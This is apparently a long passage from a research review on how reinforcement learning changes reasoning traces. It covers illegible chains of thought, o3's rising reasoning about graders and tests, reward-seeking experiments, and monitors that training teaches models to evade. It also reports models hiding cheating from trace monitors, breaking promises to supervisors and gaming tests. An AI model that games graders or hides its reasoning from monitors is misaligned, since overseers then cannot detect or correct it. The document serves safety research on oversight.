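A gentler version, which did not penalize small deviations and lowered the target gradually, produced responses of about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the text was mostly legible. The team found no good example of compressed reasoning that was both unreadable and effective. These were small models trained for short periods, so larger ones might still learn to reason this way. Length targets that are too long can also cause gibberish. One developer who trained a 4-billion-parameter model on prediction markets saw normal traces with a target of 600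 tokens, strange ones at 1,000 and complete gibberish at 1,600, though the logs no longer exist.

### Competing explanations

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange text and a way to test each. The last column of the table extends these tests to a series of checkpoints.

| Explanation | 1a3orn's prediction | Expected pattern during training |
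|---|---|---|
| Compressed but useful notation | Removing it greatly reduces accuracy | Odd words settle into consistent meanings |
| Leftover habit, reinforced by accident | Removing it does little or no harm | It spreads along with the successful reasoning it first accompanied |
| Context refreshing, where filler breaks up a repetitive line of thought | It comes in large blocks, and removing it does some harm | It grows mainly on problems where the model gets stuck |
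| Drift that nothing corrects | Penalizing it costs no accuracy | Wording wanders without any link to reward |
| Conflicting habits | It appears on unusual questions | No large increase |
| Deliberate concealment | It is more common where humans are likely to be checking | It grows mainly on prompts that suggest monitoring |

Leftover habits fit the SPAR results best, since GRPO reinforces the nonsense in a successful rollout along with the good reasoning. But chance can't fully explain which habits formed. Some of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds, so something in the starting model must have made them more likely.

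DeepSeek V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty, abbreviates words in long traces, but the abbreviations can take more tokens than the full words. For example, "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one 92-token passage of this shorthand takes only 89 tokens with the words written out. The model seems to be imitating how people write hurried notes rather than saving tokens.

Text can also be useful without meaning anything. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. So if accuracy falls when a developer deletes strange words, the words may have encoded information or may only have given the model more computation steps. Replacing them with the same number of dots would help distinguish these possibilities.

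1a3orn thinks models are unlikely to conceal their reasoning deliberately unless developers train on the content of the traces. The odd words in OpenAI's o3 were slightly more overrepresented on science questions than on alignment tests, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were hiding its reasoning.

These causes can follow one another. 1a3orn suggests that a habit might begin by accident, survive because it helps clear the context, and later become useful notation. So a deletion test at one checkpoint wouldn't show what the same words do 1,000 steps later.

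One proposed test for compression measures the entropy of word choice, calculated from how often each token appears across all the traces. This differs from token entropy. In a small comparison, word-choice entropy was about 0.7 bits (0.49 nats) lower in traces from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B than in traces from a version without the RL. That is evidence against dense packing of information, but the RL might first remove decorative language and only later compress what remains, in which case entropy would fall and then rise in a J-shaped curve.

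Nobody has tested this prediction on a series of checkpoints, because the researcher who proposed it found no public run with enough of them. Even if the curve appeared, it wouldn't prove compression, because repetition could produce the initial fall and random words could produce the later rise. The developer would also need to show that the added variety helped the model answer.

### Natural result or faulty recipe

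Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based RL naturally leads to strange text or only some training recipes do. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give the most formal argument that it happens naturally. They define language drift as the expected KL divergence between human language and the model's traces and answers. They prove that rewarding only correct answers puts no upper limit on drift, while fine-tuning on a fixed set of written examples limits it. They acknowledge that although RL allows unlimited drift, it need not cause drift in practice.

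They also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep traces monitorable without losing performance. The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer the rest of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces they do. If the model's chance of answering correctly rises from 99.9% to 99.9999%, its drift nearly triples, from 0.37 to 1.06, even though the traces haven't changed. Sullivan and Koller argue that a better answer after the same trace still changes what the trace means, but a reader would find the text just as legible.

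Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more relevant to developers. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, with five runs of RL and five of fine-tuning for each. Other models then tried to guess each final answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. RL made Llama's and Gemma's traces harder for these models to use than fine-tuning did, even at similar accuracy, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so they conclude that drift occurs when a task is new to the model. That is plausible, but the three models also differ in many other ways. The fine-tuned models had also learned from written solutions, which gave them an advantage in legibility.

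Meta's report on its CWM code model, quoted in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, provides evidence from a larger run. Gibberish usually earns less reward and declines early in RL, but it can increase later if some gibberish rollouts succeed, especially on software tasks. A readable trace at step 500 therefore doesn't guarantee that traces will be readable at step 5,000. R1-Zero's mixed languages and the foreign script in GPT-5.3-Codex also suggest that the problem affects more than one company.

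Those who attribute unreadable reasoning to the training recipe point out that o3's traces are much stranger than those of many later models, including more capable ones. R1 is readable on a properly configured server, and SPAR's models usually stayed readable at ordinary temperatures. The model that RL starts from also matters. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that fine-tuning made traces more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations. A model that already writes this way before RL may continue to do so.

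Both sides cite Claude. Its traces are legible and its performance is strong, so a capable model can have readable reasoning. But Anthropic trained some Claude models on their traces, partly by accident, and later models learned from the traces of earlier ones. Claude's traces therefore aren't evidence of what happens when a reward depends only on answers.

The dispute is hard to settle with finished models because one side can attribute any legible model to hidden countermeasures, while the other can blame any illegible model on a bad training recipe. A useful experiment would start several copies of one model from reasoning traces written in different styles, train them all with the same answer-only reward, and publish their legibility at every checkpoint. On present evidence, outcome rewards allow strange text, and the starting traces and training settings strongly influence whether it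 appears.

### What a legibility score adds

A legibility score can detect nonsense that contains no repetition or language mixing. The repetition and language-mix rates help interpret the score. If legibility falls as the language-mix rate rises, a bilingual reader may still understand the traces. If legibility falls while both rates stay flat, the cause may be nonsense, compressed notation or a judge that scores technical language too low, and someone has to read a sample of the traces to find out which.

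Measured legibility depends on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of correct traces to two weaker models and measured how often those models could finish the problem. R1 ranked third of 12 models on this test, although it was among the least legible in Jose's study. Targon's faulty setup may explain part of the conflict, but the tests also measure different things. A long, untidy trace can help a weak model by spelling out steps that the model needs and a polished trace may skip.

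A readable trace can still be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewarding the answer doesn't make the trace a valid derivation of it. A high legibility score means that a reader can check the reasoning, but someone still has to check it.

Accuracy can't replace any of these measurements. RL discourages nonsense that leads to wrong answers, so nonsense that doesn't reduce accuracy is the most likely to survive. In Jose's QwQ samples, legibility accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness (a correlation of 0.061). Across Roytburg and colleagues' models, the more accurate ones tended to have slightly less helpful traces (a correlation of −0.39). In SPAR's high-temperature arithmetic runs, an alarm based on accuracy would not have gone off even as the traces filled with nonsense.

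Accuracy is still useful for finding the cause of a drop in legibility. If both fall, as they did on Targon's server, the developer should check the sampling software before blaming the training. If legibility falls on the probe set but accuracy holds, the reward doesn't penalize the change, so it may continue for the rest of the run.

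## Word counts across training in OpenAI's o3 and the goblin investigation

The subject matter of a reasoning trace can change while the trace stays readable and ordinary in length. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the model wrote more and more often about what might be grading or watching it. A developer can track such a change by counting how often the traces mention a topic at each checkpoint, but only if they know which topic to count. OpenAI had the same problem with the growing use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers. It found the likely cause by comparing the rewards for outputs with and without the word.

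### Reasoning about graders in o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI analysed a period of o3's RL training that aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a scenario's story. In a test called Log Falsification, for example, the model runs a treatment plant whose readings exceed a limit. Reasoning about penalties for the plant is part of the story, but speculating that the test's scoring program looks for certain keywords is metagaming.

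In one kind of metagaming, the model remarks that the scenario looks like an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI reports that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. On hard engineering tasks, such remarks stayed at zero while metagaming in general increased. A developer who ran only the engineering tasks and counted only remarks about alignment tests would have seen no change.

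The model probably had not become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers asked it afterwards to tell test transcripts from real ones, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. This suggests that it had instead become more inclined to mention testing.

The rate also depends heavily on the task. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a co-author describes about 100 scenarios in which the user explicitly permits a risky action. Only one produced extensive reasoning about grading. Very simple coding tasks and single-turn chats produced almost none, so a probe set of these would have missed the trend.

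The increase in reasoning about evaluation also depended on incentives. In one version of a test, the prompt stated that a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform. In a second version, a low score would block deployment instead. Both prompts stated that the model was being evaluated, but reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version.

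### Flat length and little reward hacking

In Log Falsification, the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant, so an alarm on trace length would not have gone off. Longer traces could otherwise explain a rise like this without any change in what the model tends to write about. If every 1,000 tokens has a 5% chance of mentioning a grader, a 2,000-token trace has a 10% chance of at least one mention and a 10,000-token trace has a 40% chance.

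The rise in metagaming did not signal reward hacking in this run either. OpenAI reports that observed successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments. Some exploits may have gone unnoticed, and the model did search its environment for a grader more often as training went on. Still, a developer who treated metagaming as a sign of reward hacking would have stopped the run and not found the problem they expected.

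Metagaming also did not track misbehaviour. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety board, reasoning about oversight increased, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. The main reason to measure metagaming is that it makes test results harder to interpret. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, its score is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

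A fall in metagaming is even harder to interpret. Between the end of this stage and the release of o3, metagaming in Log Falsification dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down. Over the same interval, in the test with an incentive to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

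### Words that changed meaning

Counting words takes far less computing than having a language model read every trace, but o3's words for oversight changed during training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in the run but became more frequent, and a growing share of their uses referred to something outside the story that scored or monitored the model.

Frequency alone can greatly understate a change in how a word is used. Suppose "scoreboard" appears 20 times per million tokens at an early checkpoint, and 10% of those uses refer to a grader. At a later checkpoint it appears 60 times per million tokens, and 70% refer to a grader. The word has become three times as frequent, but its uses for a grader have risen 21-fold, from 2 to 42 per million tokens. Measuring that second rise requires reading each use in context.

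OpenAI found these words only through extensive manual review. It contrasts them with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning. A program can find words like "disclaim" by comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in ordinary web text and listing the extreme outliers. "Scoreboard" is a normal word in a normal sentence, so a legibility judge or a search for gibberish would be unlikely to flag it.

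The name "Redwood" shows a similar problem. Redwood Research is an AI-safety organization, and across five of the alignment tests the model used its name more often than "OpenAI". But the model generally applied the name to things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment, including in traces about imagined "similar tasks", so counting every use as a reference to the organization would misread most of them.

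A fixed list of keywords therefore becomes less reliable as training continues. If the list contains "grader" and "reward" but the model starts using "watchers" instead, the count can fall while the reasoning it was meant to track increases. One remedy is to have a language model flag passages about oversight every few checkpoints, then list the words that are unusually common in those passages and have a person check the new ones.

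OpenAI now tracks metagaming in this broader way. For the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), an earlier model read the reasoning traces and flagged any metagaming. The rate during training varied widely between datasets and steps, with a slight upward trend overall, and it fell significantly on some evaluations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a slight increase over training, which varies by dataset. It separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI cautions that this judgement relies on interpreting the trace and doesn't establish what caused the action.

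### Changing what the model believes about the grader

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested the causal question directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what checkpoints from the same o3 run believed about their grader and measured whether the checkpoints' behaviour changed accordingly. They call this dependence of behaviour on beliefs about the grader "reward-seeking". The measure doesn't rely on what the traces mention. The team is not independent of the metagaming post, though, because it includes both people who wrote it.

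The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature $f$ and another authority, such as the users, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of outputs with the feature, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other authority, and $\text{logit}\,p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the other authority. The other authority is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader favors might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

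The team used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints to cover every combination of the three choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew from early to late training in every pair that included the grader. It changed comparatively little in the other pairs.

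The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

This is good evidence that the rise in metagaming reflected a change in what drives the model, not just more frequent mentions of graders. On two of the four main coding evaluations, however, the increase was smaller and the results were mixed. Later checkpoints might also absorb the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The flat pairings are weaker support than they look, because a model indifferent between users and EU law would show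 almost no gap however well it remembered the documents.

The team also tested the method on models with known habits. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on one style feature, compared with 33 for the original. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that reward-seeking and reward hacking don't imply each other. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without considering a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well when the grader is sound. This fits the o3 run, where sensitivity to the grader increased and observed hacking stayed low.

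Counts of written reasoning can miss this sensitivity. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the run, apparently the early and late ones, reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so a developer comparing only those rates would have seen almost no difference. But the behavioural test takes far more work. Each copy trains on roughly 20 million tokens of documents, so 36 copies require about 720 million training tokens per checkpoint. A developer would probably run the test on a few checkpoints and use counts for the rest.

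### Finding the source of the goblins

The goblin investigation covered ChatGPT's answers, not its reasoning traces. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two need separate counts because a phrase that recurs in a trace is weak evidence about the answer. The investigation's method also works on traces if the developer has kept the rollouts and their scores.

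OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company checked for verbal tics in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, and it did not find the rise especially alarming at the time.

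After the words became more common again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a prompt asking for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). A general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities.

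The prompt partly explained the concentration, but mentions also seemed to increase with each new model, so OpenAI suspected the training. It compared RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This reward did not by itself explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied it only with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of goblins over training with and without the prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. This is what would happen if training raised the word's logit by the same amount everywhere. For example, raising the logit by 1.1 would roughly triple the probability of a rare word, from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Only the first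 change would be visible on a chart of percentage points.

The parallel growth supports OpenAI's conclusion that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, but another reward that favoured mentions of creatures under every prompt could produce the same pattern. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would better distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI also found that the habit could pass from one model to the next through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in that data for GPT-5.5. Suppose a word appears in 1% of a model's outputs and RL triples its odds. If the next model learns from the resulting outputs, it starts at about 3%, and the same reward then raises that to about 8%. Removing the reward at that point would stop it from pushing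 the rate higher, but the model would still use the word more often than the first model did originally.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt for its Codex coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and also banned mentions of raccoons and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

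Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when the Nerdy personality disappeared, although that alone did not change the model's weights. A ban in the prompt can also hide a habit that remains in the weights. To check whether training has removed the habit, a developer needs a probe set whose prompts neither invite nor forbid the words.

### A worked comparison of rewards

The comparison works on rollouts that the trainer has already scored. For each prompt, the developer averages the scores of outputs that contain the word and subtracts the average for outputs that do not. With $K$ prompts that have outputs of both kinds, the average uplift is

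$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

The table gives an invented example with three prompts and eight rollouts for each.

| Prompt | Outputs with "goblin" | Their average score | Outputs without | Their average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a fantasy game | 6 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Explain a tax form | 1 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
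| Fix a program | 2 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The average uplift is 0.07. If the developer instead pooled all 24 outputs, those with the word would average 0.71 and those without it 0.50, a difference of 0.21. Most of that difference is because goblins appear mainly in answers about the fantasy game, which score well with or without the word. Comparing only outputs that answer the same prompt removes this effect.

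OpenAI reports the share of datasets with a positive uplift, 76.2%, but not the average uplift, so readers can't tell whether the typical uplift was large enough to matter. If the word made no difference, about half the datasets would show a positive uplift by chance. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive. Chance would produce 16 or more positives out of 21 about 1.3% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets. The result would be less certain if the datasets share prompts or styles, which they might.

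### Other features that come with the word

A positive uplift doesn't show that the reward model responds to the word itself. Suppose it scores playful answers 0.7 and plain ones 0.5, whether or not they mention goblins. If 80% of answers with goblins are playful and only 30% of the others are, the average scores are 0.66 and 0.56. The 0.10 uplift comes entirely from playfulness.

This distinction hardly matters for predicting whether the word will spread, because use of "goblin" would increase along with the playfulness, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy. If the reward model favours whimsical metaphors in general, a penalty on "goblin" may lead the trained model to mention some other creature more often. OpenAI's search did find other tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

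A test that edits the word out of an answer and scores it again can mislead, because the rewrite may change other things too. *RATE* (2024) gives an example that tests whether starting a text with a vowel affects a reward model's score. One text that started with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, which suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, but the rewrite had also corrected the typos. A second rewrite, which made the corrected text start with a vowel again, still scored −5.6, so the vowel had not lowered the score.

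*RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, so that both texts have been through the model. For goblins, a developer could have a model replace the creature with a plain phrase and then put a creature back, and compare the scores of the two versions. The method assumes that the side effects of the two rewrites are similar enough to cancel out.

### Words nobody thought to count

OpenAI could compare rewards for "goblin" because a researcher happened to notice the word. A program can instead compare the frequency of every word at two checkpoints, but detecting changes in rare words requires very large samples. Suppose a word appears once per million tokens and its frequency then rises by 175%. In samples of 10 million tokens, the expected counts are 10 and 27.5. A difference that large would occur by chance for about 0.4% of words, or around 200 false alarms in a vocabulary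 of 50,000. In samples of 100 million tokens, the expected counts are 100 and 275, and the increase is clearly distinguishable from chance.

Even a complete scan produces a list that someone has to interpret. Wu and colleagues stress that raw frequency isn't enough to identify a tic, because technical writing needs repetition and some stock phrases help the reader. They recommend comparing the text with writing that serves a similar purpose. OpenAI had to make a similar judgement about the word "frog", and found that most uses were legitimate.

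Some habits have no characteristic word. *UNMASK* (2026) searched human preference judgements for surface features that predict which answer people prefer. Most of the features it found were structural, such as length, the number of items in a list and the amount of formatting, which counts of particular words or phrases can't measure. In one category, none of its 95 candidate features was significant. That category may have no such bias, or it may have one that none of the candidates described.

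*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the scores instead of a list of features. It took 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model, generated possible explanations for the model's preferences, and filtered them with counterfactual tests. Six possible exploits remained, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. A developer could apply this method to the highest- and lowest-scoring traces at each checkpoint, but only if the grader reads the traces. If the grader scores only final answers, as in much of reasoning RL, the developer can still compare rewards for traces with and without a given word. Higher rewards for traces with the word would then mean that it occurs more often in traces that lead to correct answers, as language mixing did in the bilingual experiments.

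## What happens when the reward can see the reasoning

Measurements of a reasoning trace are easiest to trust when the reward doesn't depend on the trace. Developers deliberately make the reward depend on it when they penalize suspicious or untidy reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had also done this by accident. Experiments with small models suggest that penalizing only the answer can change the trace too.

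### The 2025 monitoring experiment

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) first observed a frontier model as it trained on coding tasks. The reward depended on passing a set of tests, and the model found two shortcuts that passed them in nearly every environment without solving the task. A simple text search could identify both shortcuts afterwards, so the team could check how often each of two monitors had caught them. Both monitors were GPT-4o prompted to look for cheating, but only one could read the model's reasoning trace.

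| | Actions and outputs only | Trace as well |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, first shortcut | 40% | 93% |
| Caught, second shortcut | 80% | 97% |
| Caught, both together | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags that were one of the two shortcuts | 81% | 77% |

The last row understates both monitors, because they also flagged other kinds of cheating, which count here as false alarms.

The monitors' verdicts did not affect that model's reward. In a second experiment, the team trained a less capable model on similar tasks, which they deliberately left open to a kind of cheating that a program could detect. The monitor in this experiment read only the trace. In the ordinary run, the model cheated more and more, but its traces described the plan openly, and by halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. In the other run, a rollout earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor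 did not flag it. This model solved more problems honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. Its traces discussed reasonable approaches to the problem even when it went on to cheat.

A simple calculation suggests why the early results looked so good. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests with probability $p$, while a cheat always passes them but is flagged by the monitor with probability $q$. The average reward for cheating is $1-q$, so cheating beats honest work only when $p < 1-q$. With $q$ at 0.95, that is true only on problems the model solves less than 5% of the time, so training mostly favours honest work. But cheats that escape the monitor get more reward than those it flags, so training also pushes $q$ down. Once $q$ reaches 0.1, cheating has the higher average reward on every problem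 the model solves less than 90% of the time.

A chart of the monitor's flags can't show whether a model has stopped cheating or started hiding it. Suppose the model cheats in 60 of 100 rollouts at one checkpoint and the monitor flags 57 of them. At a later checkpoint, it cheats in 30 of 100 and the monitor flags one. Flags have fallen by 98%, but cheating has fallen only by half. Baker and colleagues could tell the difference only because they measured cheating separately. A developer with such a measure could stop training before the hiding starts and keep the gains, but most real tasks don't have one.

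The team also tried using the monitor to filter finished samples, without affecting training. This kept the traces candid, but by the middle of training, the ordinary model often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

### Later experiments

The models in that experiment are now several generations old, but the pattern has held up. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites a finding by MacDermott and colleagues that training incentives to evade a monitor make traces less useful for monitoring, even when task accuracy is held equal. It also cites two studies in which models learned to evade monitors that read internal activations instead of text.

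Their own experiment shows that a low monitor score reveals little. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems with a known loophole. Two of their monitors cut each trace off early, had the model answer from the fragment, and penalized the trace if that early answer matched the final one, on the assumption that a model using the loophole has its answer from the start. Each monitor had three runs that differed only in the random seed.

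| Monitor | Median monitor score, all three runs | Share of final rollouts that exploited the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Five cut-off points | 0 | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| One cut-off point | 0 | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |

In the runs that failed, the models began with generic planning and filler, which pushed signs of the exploit past the cut-off point. Average scores were also a poor guide to how much a run exploited the loophole. With the single cut-off point, the run that exploited it most had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

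A third monitor, which read activations, failed because the training program took its score at a later position than the end of the model's code, where Zhou and Tao had validated it. At that later position, the score was practically zero from the first step. All three runs with this monitor ended with over 95% exploitation.

The monitors were mediocre to begin with. Given one rollout that exploited the loophole and one that didn't, they ranked the pair correctly about three times in four. A better monitor might have helped more, and three runs per monitor are too few to tell which is best. But a developer who charted only the scores would have counted all six runs with the two early-answer monitors as successes, when at least three had failed.

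### When the two parts of a reward conflict

Not every reward on the trace leads to hiding. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhou and Tao also summarize, explain the mixed record by splitting the reward into a part that depends only on the output $y$ and a part that depends only on the trace $z$:

$$R = R_{\text{output}}(y) + R_{\text{trace}}(z)$$

The output part shapes the work the model does, and the trace part shapes the words it writes. They distinguish three relations between the parts:

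- The parts are in conflict if no trace that scores well can honestly describe the work needed for a good output. A penalty for mentioning cheating, in a task where cheating pays, is the standard case.
- They are orthogonal if some trace can do both. A reward for writing in capital letters would be orthogonal, since a model can describe its cheating in capitals.
- They are aligned if writing a high-scoring trace leads the model to better outputs, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a proof.

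In Kaufmann and colleagues' two test environments, traces became less useful for monitoring only when parts of the reward conflicted, as predicted. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may be why no hiding appeared in some earlier experiments. But two toy environments are limited evidence, and the theory assumes that the traces are candid before training starts.

It is useful in practice because a developer can classify a reward before using any compute. I expect the metrics described so far to be classified as follows, though nobody has tested this metric by metric.

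| The reward favours | Usual relation to the task | Where conflict begins |
|---|---|---|
| The expected language | Orthogonal, since either language can express the same steps | The model reasons better in another language, as on Hindi prompts |
| No repeated text | Orthogonal, or aligned when loops use up the token limit | The task needs the same check many times, or filler gives the model useful extra computation |
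| Low entropy | Orthogonal once the model has settled on a method | The problem requires comparing alternatives |
| Fewer tokens | Orthogonal while the target leaves room for every step | The target is shorter than the necessary working |
| High legibility | Orthogonal or aligned | The judge marks down unwelcome content as well as unclear writing |
| Traces specific to the prompt | Orthogonal, since copying the puzzle is enough | Rarely |
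| No mention of graders | Orthogonal when thinking about the grader gains nothing | Thinking about the grader raises the score |

The table omits grader disagreement because that measure usually compares verdicts on the answer. Rewarding agreement between two graders that judge only the answer changes the output part and leaves the trace part at zero.

Rewarding single-language or non-repetitive text usually doesn't conflict with scoring well. Rewarding shorter reasoning is riskier. Kaufmann and colleagues included a length penalty among their conflicting rewards, on a task that required tracking a series of coin flips, and the model resorted to abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

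The relation can also change during a run. A language reward may be orthogonal at step 500 but in conflict at step 5,000 if the model has since come to rely on switching languages. The script-blocking test described earlier can detect this.

An orthogonal reward can still make the metric it uses unreliable. DeepSeek's language reward probably hid no reasoning, but it did stop the language-mix rate from showing the underlying drift. Similarly, a model penalized for repeating four-word sequences could reword its loop on each pass. The repetition rate would then be low, even though a monitor reading the trace could still see that the model was stuck.

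### Traces exposed by accident

Anthropic's policy is to avoid directly influencing the reasoning trace during RL. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of RL episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases the code passed the traces to preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood Research applies the 8% figure to all three models. Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

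Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had already reported a separate error of this kind, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds a third case, Claude Opus 4, which it attributes to unclear priorities within the company.

Redwood Research argues that reading the exact grader input for 100 random episodes would probably have caught the largest error. At an exposure rate of 8%, the chance that 100 episodes include at least one exposed trace is 99.98%. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so rare errors need an automated check. Redwood suggests changing only the trace in an episode and seeing whether the reward changes. It guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

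The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect when the reward had been exposed to traces, scanned its past training runs, and found some cases. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which examined a draft of OpenAI's report, a grader that could see the trace scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories.

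### Two tests of harm

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage, and it relied on two tests.

OpenAI had graders with and without access to the trace score the same rollouts. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts, so access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the rewards.

The other test followed a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The score comes from OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* and measures how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its trace. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

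A constant score is good evidence against a large, general loss of monitorability. But trace length also matters, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models become more monitorable as they write longer traces. If traces grew during the affected stages, the score could have stayed level while each thousand tokens revealed less.

### How both tests could miss a rare effect

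Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. Its remaining worry is an effect too rare for either test to detect.

Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions a misaligned goal such as gaining power, and that the grader lowers the reward in those cases and no others. The share of all trajectories in which access to the trace changes the reward is

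$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.015 \times 0.001 = 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

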